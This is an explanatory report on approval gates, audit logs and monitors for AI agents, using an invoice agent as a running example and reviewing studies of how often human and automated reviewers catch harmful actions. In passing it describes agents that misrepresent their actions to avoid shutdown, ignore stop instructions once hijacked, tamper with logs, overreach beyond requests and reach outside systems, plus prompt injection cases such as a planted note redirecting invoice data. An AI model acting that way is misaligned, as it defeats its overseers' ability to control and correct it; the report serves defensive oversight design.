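LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, compares each tool call with a list the developer has written and pauses if the tool is listed. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, or reject it with feedback. If the tool is meant to ask a person a question, the reviewer can choose "respond", and their answer becomes the tool's result. The developer can also make the pause depend on the details of the call, so the invoice agent might pause only for payments above £5,000.

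Small mistakes in the setup can defeat the gate. LangChain warns reviewers not to use "respond" to refuse an action, because the agent will treat the refusal as a successful result. If a reviewer makes large changes to a proposed action, the agent can rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. The software also checks the pause condition again when work resumes. Suppose the condition pauses any edit after the tenth in an hour. If the clerk rejects the eleventh edit after the hour has passed, the condition no longer applies, and the edit goes through despite the rejection.

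The products also differ in whom they ask for confirmation. An employee who confirms their own leave request shows that the agent interpreted it correctly, but not that they are entitled to the leave. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a protection against prompt injection. This works if the user is honest and the malicious text came from elsewhere. It may not work if the invoice agent asks the sender of an e-mail to confirm a new bank account, because the sender could be the fraudster.

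### Who sets the rule?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Approval guards against errors in the agent's judgement, and the same errors can affect whether it asks. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will see no reason to ask before deleting it. A prompt injection that makes a change of bank details look routine may also make approval look unnecessary.

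Operator followed this rule only in part, since OpenAI's staff wrote the policy but the model applied it. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI moved from a single policy trained into the model to written policies that the model reads. OpenAI can now revise its rules quickly, and developers can add their own. An organisation therefore has more say over the policy but still relies on the model to follow it. LangChain's list works more like the gate in Dhuri's experiment. Ordinary code pauses the call whatever the model concludes, so the list is the better choice for actions that could do serious harm.

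The agencies also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is compatible with their rule as long as the agent can request extra approvals but can't skip required ones.

The company's accounts manager knows what a wrong payment costs and the administrator knows which tool calls could produce one, so they need to write the list of actions that require approval together. They also have to decide what happens to tools that aren't on it. LangChain lets them run without approval. IMDA recommends refusing new kinds of action that have no approval policy, and refusing by default when reviewers are unreachable. The second rule means some invoices will wait over a weekend.

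Users can also help decide which actions need approval. IMDA suggests letting them add their own limits to the organisation's, such as an amount of spending above which the agent must ask. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a case study in IMDA's framework, lets a user or organisation choose looser settings for a prototype and stricter ones for a project with access to live systems. But many users may not want to decide in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could write standing rules for an agent, and most of the rules they wrote told it to ask them each time.

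### Choosing the actions to gate

The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these combine. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to bank details is wrong or fraudulent, and each bad change costs the company £20,000 that it can't recover. The expected loss is £20 per change. If phoning the supplier takes £6 of a clerk's time, the calls pay for themselves if they catch at least 30% of the bad changes. A wrong postal address might occur once in 100 changes but cost only £10 to correct, so the expected loss is 10p per change, which is less than the cost of having a clerk check it for a minute.

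Whether an action can be reversed affects the size of the loss, and often it can be reversed only for a limited time. Staff can restore an old account number at no cost until the next payment run. After that, they have to try to get the money back from a bank.

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate, because a fraudster can reuse a message that works, so one bad change in 1,000 could soon become one in 50. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should never carry out high-impact actions without prior approval, a minimum that doesn't depend on likelihood. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records.

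IMDA lists four triggers for approval. Two of them, high stakes and irreversibility, match the agencies' criteria. Its examples of high-stakes actions are edits to sensitive data and final decisions in medicine or law. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. A third trigger is the boundaries users set for themselves.

The remaining trigger is outlier behaviour, such as using a system outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This trigger can also catch repeated actions that limits on single tool calls miss. For example, a gate that counts changes to bank details could stop the agent at the fifth change in an afternoon.

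Developers seem to make similar distinctions. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files and 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Of the respondents, 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data.

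The table applies these criteria to the invoice agent, assuming that the company pays suppliers by bank transfer.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier mailbox and look up a purchase order | Automatic | It changes nothing, and other limits restrict what the agent can see |
| Prepare a payment within the order's value | Automatic | A person still has to release it, so staff can correct it first |
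| Correct a postal address | Automatic, with a weekly review | Errors are cheap and staff can restore the old address |
| Change a bank account | Gated | The loss is large and may be permanent after the next payment run |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Gated | The clerk relies on this number to check changes of bank details |
| Reactivate an inactive supplier | Gated | Purchasing may have had a reason that the agent can't see |
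| Prepare a payment above the order's value | Gated | It may be a freight charge or a misplaced decimal point |
| Release a payment | Forbidden | It is hard to reverse, and the agent's job doesn't require it |
| Delete or alter the audit log | Forbidden | It would destroy the evidence needed to investigate errors |
| Change its own permissions or this list | Forbidden | It would make every other limit optional |

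The company should withhold the permissions for forbidden actions, so that no reviewer can approve one by accident. Payments above the order's value go to a person for approval instead of being stopped by a fixed cap, which would have blocked every invoice that included a freight charge.

One approval can also cover a batch of work in advance. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, limits expense claims, and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director makes one decision a month instead of one for each employee, but an error that stays under the cap could still go through.

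### What a reviewer needs

A request for approval should describe the action's effect in plain words. IMDA recommends a short request that makes the risk clear, rather than long logs or raw data. For example, when CodeBuddy proposes a complicated database command, it explains that the command will make a compressed backup and leave the original data unchanged.

However, if the agent writes the explanation, the explanation may repeat the agent's mistakes. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. For a change of bank details, ordinary code should therefore fill in the facts: the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the sender's address, and the payments due to go to the new account. The agent can add its reasons below them.

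Reviewers need enough time to check those facts. If the invoice agent's gates produce 30 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, someone needs an hour and a half a day. A clerk who already has a full day's work will probably spend a few seconds on each. IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is usually right.

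A competent approver knows both the work and how the agent tends to fail. The recruitment-software company X0PA, another of IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. It trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual careers and to be less reliable about candidates with little recorded history. Similarly, an accounts clerk would need to know that the invoice agent confuses suppliers with similar names.

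A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. A clerk who delays a large supplier's payment to check it by phone must not get into trouble when the supplier complains. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written reason whether they approve or reject. If only refusals needed a reason, approving would be easier.

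### Stopping and reversing

Whoever supervises an agent must be able to stop it without its cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, and an agent that an attacker has hijacked might ignore an instruction to stop. The stop control should therefore act on the systems around the agent. For the invoice agent, one button could halt the program, disable its service account and hold every unreleased payment it has prepared. It should also halt any sub-agents. The clerks should have access to the button, since they will probably notice a problem before the administrator does.

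Restarting also carries risks. LangChain warns that if a reviewer sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the approved tools may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. If the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run twice, so the invoice agent could prepare the same payment twice.

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can return it to known good behaviour. Returning to an earlier version restores the agent but not the supplier records it has changed. To restore those, the company needs a copy of each old value, stored where the agent has no write access.

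An agent may be a poor choice for undoing its own changes. OpenAI tested whether coding models could do this after a long task while leaving the user's changes alone. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.18 for perfect reversal and 0.53 for preserving the user's work, and the two earlier models scored lower on both. OpenAI chose difficult cases, and newer models may do better. Restoring saved values with ordinary code avoids the problem.

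### Relaxing the gates

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation starts with strict approval requirements and relaxes them as the agent builds a record of reliable work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw the agent's access. The accounts department might require approval for every edit in the first month and then only for those in the table, which would leave clerks more time for each remaining request.

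The main objection is that a good record on routine cases is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the agent has proposed 300 changes of bank details, all correct. With no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% here. At £20,000 per failure, the expected loss could be as high as £200 per change, far more than the £6 phone call. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct changes, or more than eleven years at five a week.

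Even this calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If one change in 1,000 is bad, there is a 74% chance that a run of 300 contains none, and the record is then evidence only that the agent can process genuine requests. Fraudsters may also send more fraudulent requests if they learn that approval is no longer required.

The record may also be less reliable than it looks. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The company should count an edit as correct only after independent confirmation, such as a supplier acknowledging payment.

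Graduated autonomy therefore works best for frequent actions where mistakes cost little. At fifty address changes a day, the agent would reach 3,000 in twelve weeks, and a mistake after that would cost about £10. Changes of bank details should still need a person's approval, however good the agent's record is. For rare cases, the company can gather evidence by giving the agent unusual invoices in a test system. It should repeat those tests whenever it changes the model, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

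## Do human reviewers catch harmful actions?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects harmful requests. If the clerk overseeing the invoice agent checks five changes of bank details a week and one in 1,000 is harmful, the clerk will see a harmful one about once every four years and will be right to approve all the others.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, where people rely on it too much, from disuse, where they ignore help they should have taken. Security researchers found similar inattention to pop-up requests. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission screens and understood them poorly, and others in which people noticed a warning less the more often they saw it.

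Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Automation bias, by contrast, can affect even the first request of the day.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it acted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

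Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know better what a command would destroy. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and published the result to explain why it was making that alternative the default.

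Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command, and testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked through fastest.

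Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation, and shorter sessions would not have made them good reviewers.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment on standing rules that Salerno and colleagues cite. The reviewers in this experiment did much better. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of e-mail, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The experiment did not involve an attacker.

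Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants approved or denied every action. Others had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The remaining participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

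| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with referrals | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but excluding them gave a similar result.

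The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block any actions. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% also measures human judgement.

The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. Both of the day's private-information actions were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked no legitimate actions, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

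When the assistant did ask, people in the rules group approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved every action. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions, and they later approved 24 of the 56 prompts about an action they had said the assistant should never take. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the checking was already done, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. The two approval rates are also not directly comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it.

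In the accounts department, a rule that the agent must ask before changing a bank account therefore works only if the clerk checks each request carefully, while a rule that the agent may never release a payment doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### Why did one group catch 60% and the other 14%?

Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach. Much of the overreach they allowed was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 accepted and which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

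There are several possible reasons why the coding testers did so much worse:

- **How common the harmful actions were.** Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who had just refused travel insurance had reason to expect more of the same. The coding testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts.
- **How plainly the prompt described the consequences.** Yan's prompts used everyday phrases such as "Read your private messages". The coding testers had to work out what a command would do.
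- **Who the reviewers were and what else they were doing.** Yan recruited members of the public and gave them nothing to do but supervise. The coding testers had a programming task to finish, and people watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else, according to older research cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*.

The standard of harm also differed. Whether a lounge pass is unwanted is a matter of taste, but Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which should have made the testers' job easier.

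All of these differed between the two studies, so comparing the studies can't separate their effects. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report a third experiment that varied only the information in the prompt. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them harmful.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from supplier invoices. Partway through, a malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only if they know what the user originally said and where the file's contents came from.

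| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

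Better information cut harmful approvals by more than half, while the share of harmful requests stayed fixed. Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group the data are also compatible with no effect. Neither the log nor the rearranged version worked well when the harm depended on a chain of steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

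The wording and content of a prompt matter a good deal, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught 45% of harmful requests, about three times the coding testers' rate. These volunteers expected to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were harmful. Either factor could explain the rest of the gap.

None of the three studies deliberately varied how common harmful requests were. Yan's groups differed by accident, because the automated reviewer and the standing rules removed many harmless prompts. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people asked about every action, about 52% for people with standing rules and 70% for people with the automated reviewer. The groups that saw a higher share of overreach were no stricter. But all three shares are far higher than would be normal in a workplace, and Hossain and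 colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare. The effect of expertise is also unsettled, because no study gave experts and laypeople the same prompts.

Reviewers also need more time when they have more to read. At the invoice agent's 30 requests a day, moving from the shortest prompt to the consequence view would raise the clerk's daily reading time from about 8 minutes to 17, which is easy to justify. For a developer who gets 200 prompts a day, the same change would raise it from 54 minutes to nearly two hours, and the developer would probably look for a way to turn the prompts off.

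### Approval in everyday use

Many developers already let AI agents take some actions without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

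Users who do see the prompts approve 97% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless.

Surveys offer better evidence of inattention, although people may misreport their own habits. In the practitioner study by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after enough similar requests "I stopped caring". Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

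The same respondents focused on requests that seemed risky. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at anything unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, as a fraudulent change of bank details would.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or expose a password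 without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code later may not reveal the harm.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. A survey can't show that awareness training is useless, but this one gives organisations little reason to rely on it.

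Problems with user review have also contributed to actual damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwritten work and leaked passwords. Some reports described security flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. User review was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the request. One prompt named a set-up script but didn't explain what the script would do.

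In most of those 105 cases, nobody was reviewing individual actions. Zhong and colleagues blame the volume of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. The reports can't show how often review fails, because people complain publicly about lost files but rarely mention a bad command they refused.

Anthropic looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This shows that people approve harmful actions on real projects as well as in a vendor's test environment. It is weaker evidence about which arrangement is safer, because users chose between the two and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

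### Plans get more scrutiny than single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Many users who rejected a plan probably just wanted the work done another way, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was harmful. But the figure shows that people read plans and are willing to reject them. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and mostly concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, while a permission prompt interrupts the work with a technical detail.

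The reasons developers give for intervening fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem better able to notice that an agent is doing the wrong job than that a particular command is dangerous.

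Plan review should therefore help most against overreach and misunderstandings. It offers little protection against prompt injection, because the agent may not read the malicious text until after the user has approved the plan. In the auditor example, a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals would have looked acceptable. The invoice agent also has no new plan to show for each invoice, so its manager could review the standard procedure once, and again whenever it changes.

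Another option is to review the agent's changes at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. The user would have to notice the harmful changes, but would make one decision about actual changes instead of dozens about commands. The invoice agent's payments already work this way, since a person releases them after the agent prepares them.

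### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable reading of all this clicking. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

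Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee AI systems, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. It argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the evidence on approval prompts also supports it.

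People who watch an agent work may not catch harmful actions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about preventing damage. An interruption can also come too late, since deleting a folder may take less than a second.

The approach suits programming because developers can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

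### What human review can still do

The experiments on approval probably understate what people can contribute. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could be recognised from the text of the prompt, a task that a model can be expected to do well. A clerk may know things that no system records, such as why purchasing dropped a supplier. People also know what they meant by their own instructions. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that its automated reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

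Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice deserves some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

If people reviewed only irreversible actions, they would have more time for each one. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, a model judged only 0.8% of tool calls to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 calls a day would take 16 irreversible actions, few enough for one reviewer to examine properly.

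Showing reviewers fewer prompts is not enough, however. Yan's automated reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, in effect marking the remaining ones as doubtful, but participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Referrals should also include information that helps the reviewer judge them. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring cases to a person when the monitoring software lacks the evidence to decide, and stating clearly what is missing.

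For the most serious actions, it is better still for the reviewer to collect the evidence themselves, as a clerk does by phoning the supplier. The clerk doesn't have to notice anything odd about the request, so the check works as well on the three-hundredth request as on the first, provided the clerk makes the call. Looking at a screen and pressing "approve" is a much weaker safeguard, though a procedures manual would list both as human approval.

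The company can measure how well its own reviewers catch bad requests by copying Anthropic's design. It could slip one fake bad request a week into the queue, with no real payment behind it, and count how many the clerks reject. The clerks would then see about 50 bad requests a year instead of one every four years, which might also keep them alert.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. A named employee who approves a change can explain the decision afterwards and has a personal reason to refuse doubtful changes. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who were less willing to give AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome. Anthropic's testers had no such responsibility, which may be part of why they approved so much.

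An approval record shows only that someone pressed a button. A reviewer's confidence isn't reliable evidence of effective oversight either, since participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, including those whose rules let most of the overreach through. If a manager gives one clerk 200 terse requests a day and a fraudulent one gets through, the manager is mostly responsible, because the manager decided how many requests the clerk would see and how much detail each one would include.

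## What should be monitored, and how much does monitoring catch?

If a clerk reviews 30 of the invoice agent's requests a day, the other 1,970 tool calls run without human review. Monitoring can cover those calls too. It has three separate jobs: recording what the agent does so that someone can reconstruct it later, detecting trouble as it happens, and blocking an action before it runs.

Suppose an edit on Monday would put a fraudster's account number in a supplier's record, and the next payment run is on Friday. Blocking the edit leaves the record unchanged. An alarm on Tuesday gives staff time to restore the old number before the payment run. A log that nobody reads until the real supplier complains only helps staff work out where the money went and which other records to check.

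### What an audit log must hold

The log should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did and why the company's systems allowed it.

| Entry | For one change to a supplier's record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The e-mail that started the job, its attachment and the sender's address | Whether the new account number came from outside |
| Tool call | "Edit supplier record", with the time | What the agent did, and in what order |
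| Arguments | The supplier number and the old and new account numbers | What changed, and how to restore it |
| Result | The records system's confirmation or error message | Whether the edit took effect |
| Identity | The agent's own account and the version of its model | Which agent acted |
| Authority | The clerk who approved the edit, or the standing rule that allowed it | Whether someone approved the edit or the approval gate failed |

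The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, and all exchanges between agents. People can easily forget to record the authority for an edit, because the edit works without it.

The agent must not be able to write to the log. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies would have a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out.

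Denying an agent write access to the log also helps when there is no attacker. An agent that enters a new account number under the wrong supplier will probably report that it updated the right one. The code that carries out each tool call should therefore write the log entry, using the supplier number that the records system received.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that organisations should treat the systems that record and display logs as critical to security, and everything an agent produces as untrusted input. Rein works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In recent incidents, agents that pursued goals their supervisors would have rejected left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, but such evidence is useful only if the agent can't tamper with it.

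Even a complete log can be hard to use, partly because the agent sends the model the whole text again on each pass through its loop. Suppose an invoice takes seven tool calls, the text starts at ten pages, and each result adds one page. Over eight passes, including one for the closing answer, the model receives 108 pages, only 17 of them distinct. At 300 invoices a day, a log that saved everything would grow by 32,400 pages a day, and one that saved only new material by 5,100. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging for this reason, provided it keeps the critical information.

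The agencies note that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, so an investigator can't reliably find out why it did something by rerunning it. Tools may also act outside the monitored system, so the company may need to combine the agent's log with those of the mail server and the payment system to follow one payment. This is much easier if all three logs record the same invoice number.

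### Rules, baselines and models

The simplest way to detect trouble is a rule that someone writes in advance, such as an alert after several failed tool calls in a row. Rules take little computing power, and staff can see why one produced an alert, but a rule catches only the problems its author thought of.

A behavioural baseline is a measurement of what the agent normally does. Anomaly detection software compares new activity with the baseline and flags departures from it. The accounts department changes about five sets of bank details a week, or one per working day. If the requests arrive independently, five or more would fall on the same day by chance only about once a year, so an alarm triggered by five changes in a day would rarely be false. It would catch a hijacked agent that tried to make forty changes in an afternoon, but would miss a fraudster who needs only one change.

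The agencies warn that detection tuned to normal behaviour also has difficulty identifying an attacker who operates under a trusted agent's identity. Normal behaviour can change suddenly when the company upgrades the model or reaches the end of its financial year.

A model-based monitor is a second language model that reads a record of the agent's actions and judges whether they are acceptable. It can assess actions that no rule covers, such as an unusually worded reply to a supplier. But it adds cost and delay, makes mistakes, and may be open to prompt injection if it reads the same e-mails as the agent.

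Whatever raises an alert, a person or an automated system still has to act on it. Rein links to an OpenAI incident report about an agent that reached an outside system. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. With the same delays, the invoice agent working at its usual pace would make about 75 tool calls before the review began and another 625 before it stopped. The agencies therefore recommend that serious alerts automatically pause the agent or reduce its permissions. The clerks can restore the permissions if the alert was false.

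### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

Blocking leaves much less time, because the agent has to wait for each decision. Claude Code's auto mode is the automated reviewer from the experiment with testers by Anthropic, which has published details of its design and error rates. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

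Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer judges most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead it to allow a harmful action. It also does not receive tool results, because most injected instructions would arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

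When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and tool results, it became worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, though, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

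This design would work poorly for the invoice agent, which gets its work from e-mails instead of a user's messages. The tool calls alone would show a reviewer that the agent was trying to enter a new account number, but not who had asked for the change. If the reviewer also received the e-mail, it would be reading text that a fraudster may have written to influence it.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage receives the same material, is instructed to reason carefully, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

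Both stages apply written rules. The default rules include more than twenty grounds for blocking, such as mass deletion, switching off logging, and sending internal data outside. An organisation can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if the session is running unattended.

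### Error rates on Anthropic's own data

Anthropic published results for this reviewer in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. With the second stage, the rate fell to 0.4%.

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On 52 real cases of overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

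A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is about nine missed actions. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on such cases (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same cases, which usually makes a system look better than it would on new ones.

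Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the errors about consent described in the previous section. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treats that as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March. It now receives information about whether a destination for code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic also now classes sending code or secrets outside as something the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. These changes probably help, since each supplies a fact the reviewer lacked. The 89% block rate in the experiment with 1,053 testers is also newer, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and most overreach isn't.

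The closest thing to a result from everyday use is a comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. In it, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of an action that severe. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

However, the company doesn't report how many sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode, so the shares could differ even if both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. For example, ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 159 flagged manual sessions but 2.4% of 417 flagged auto mode sessions. All the sessions also came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison gives some support to auto mode, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

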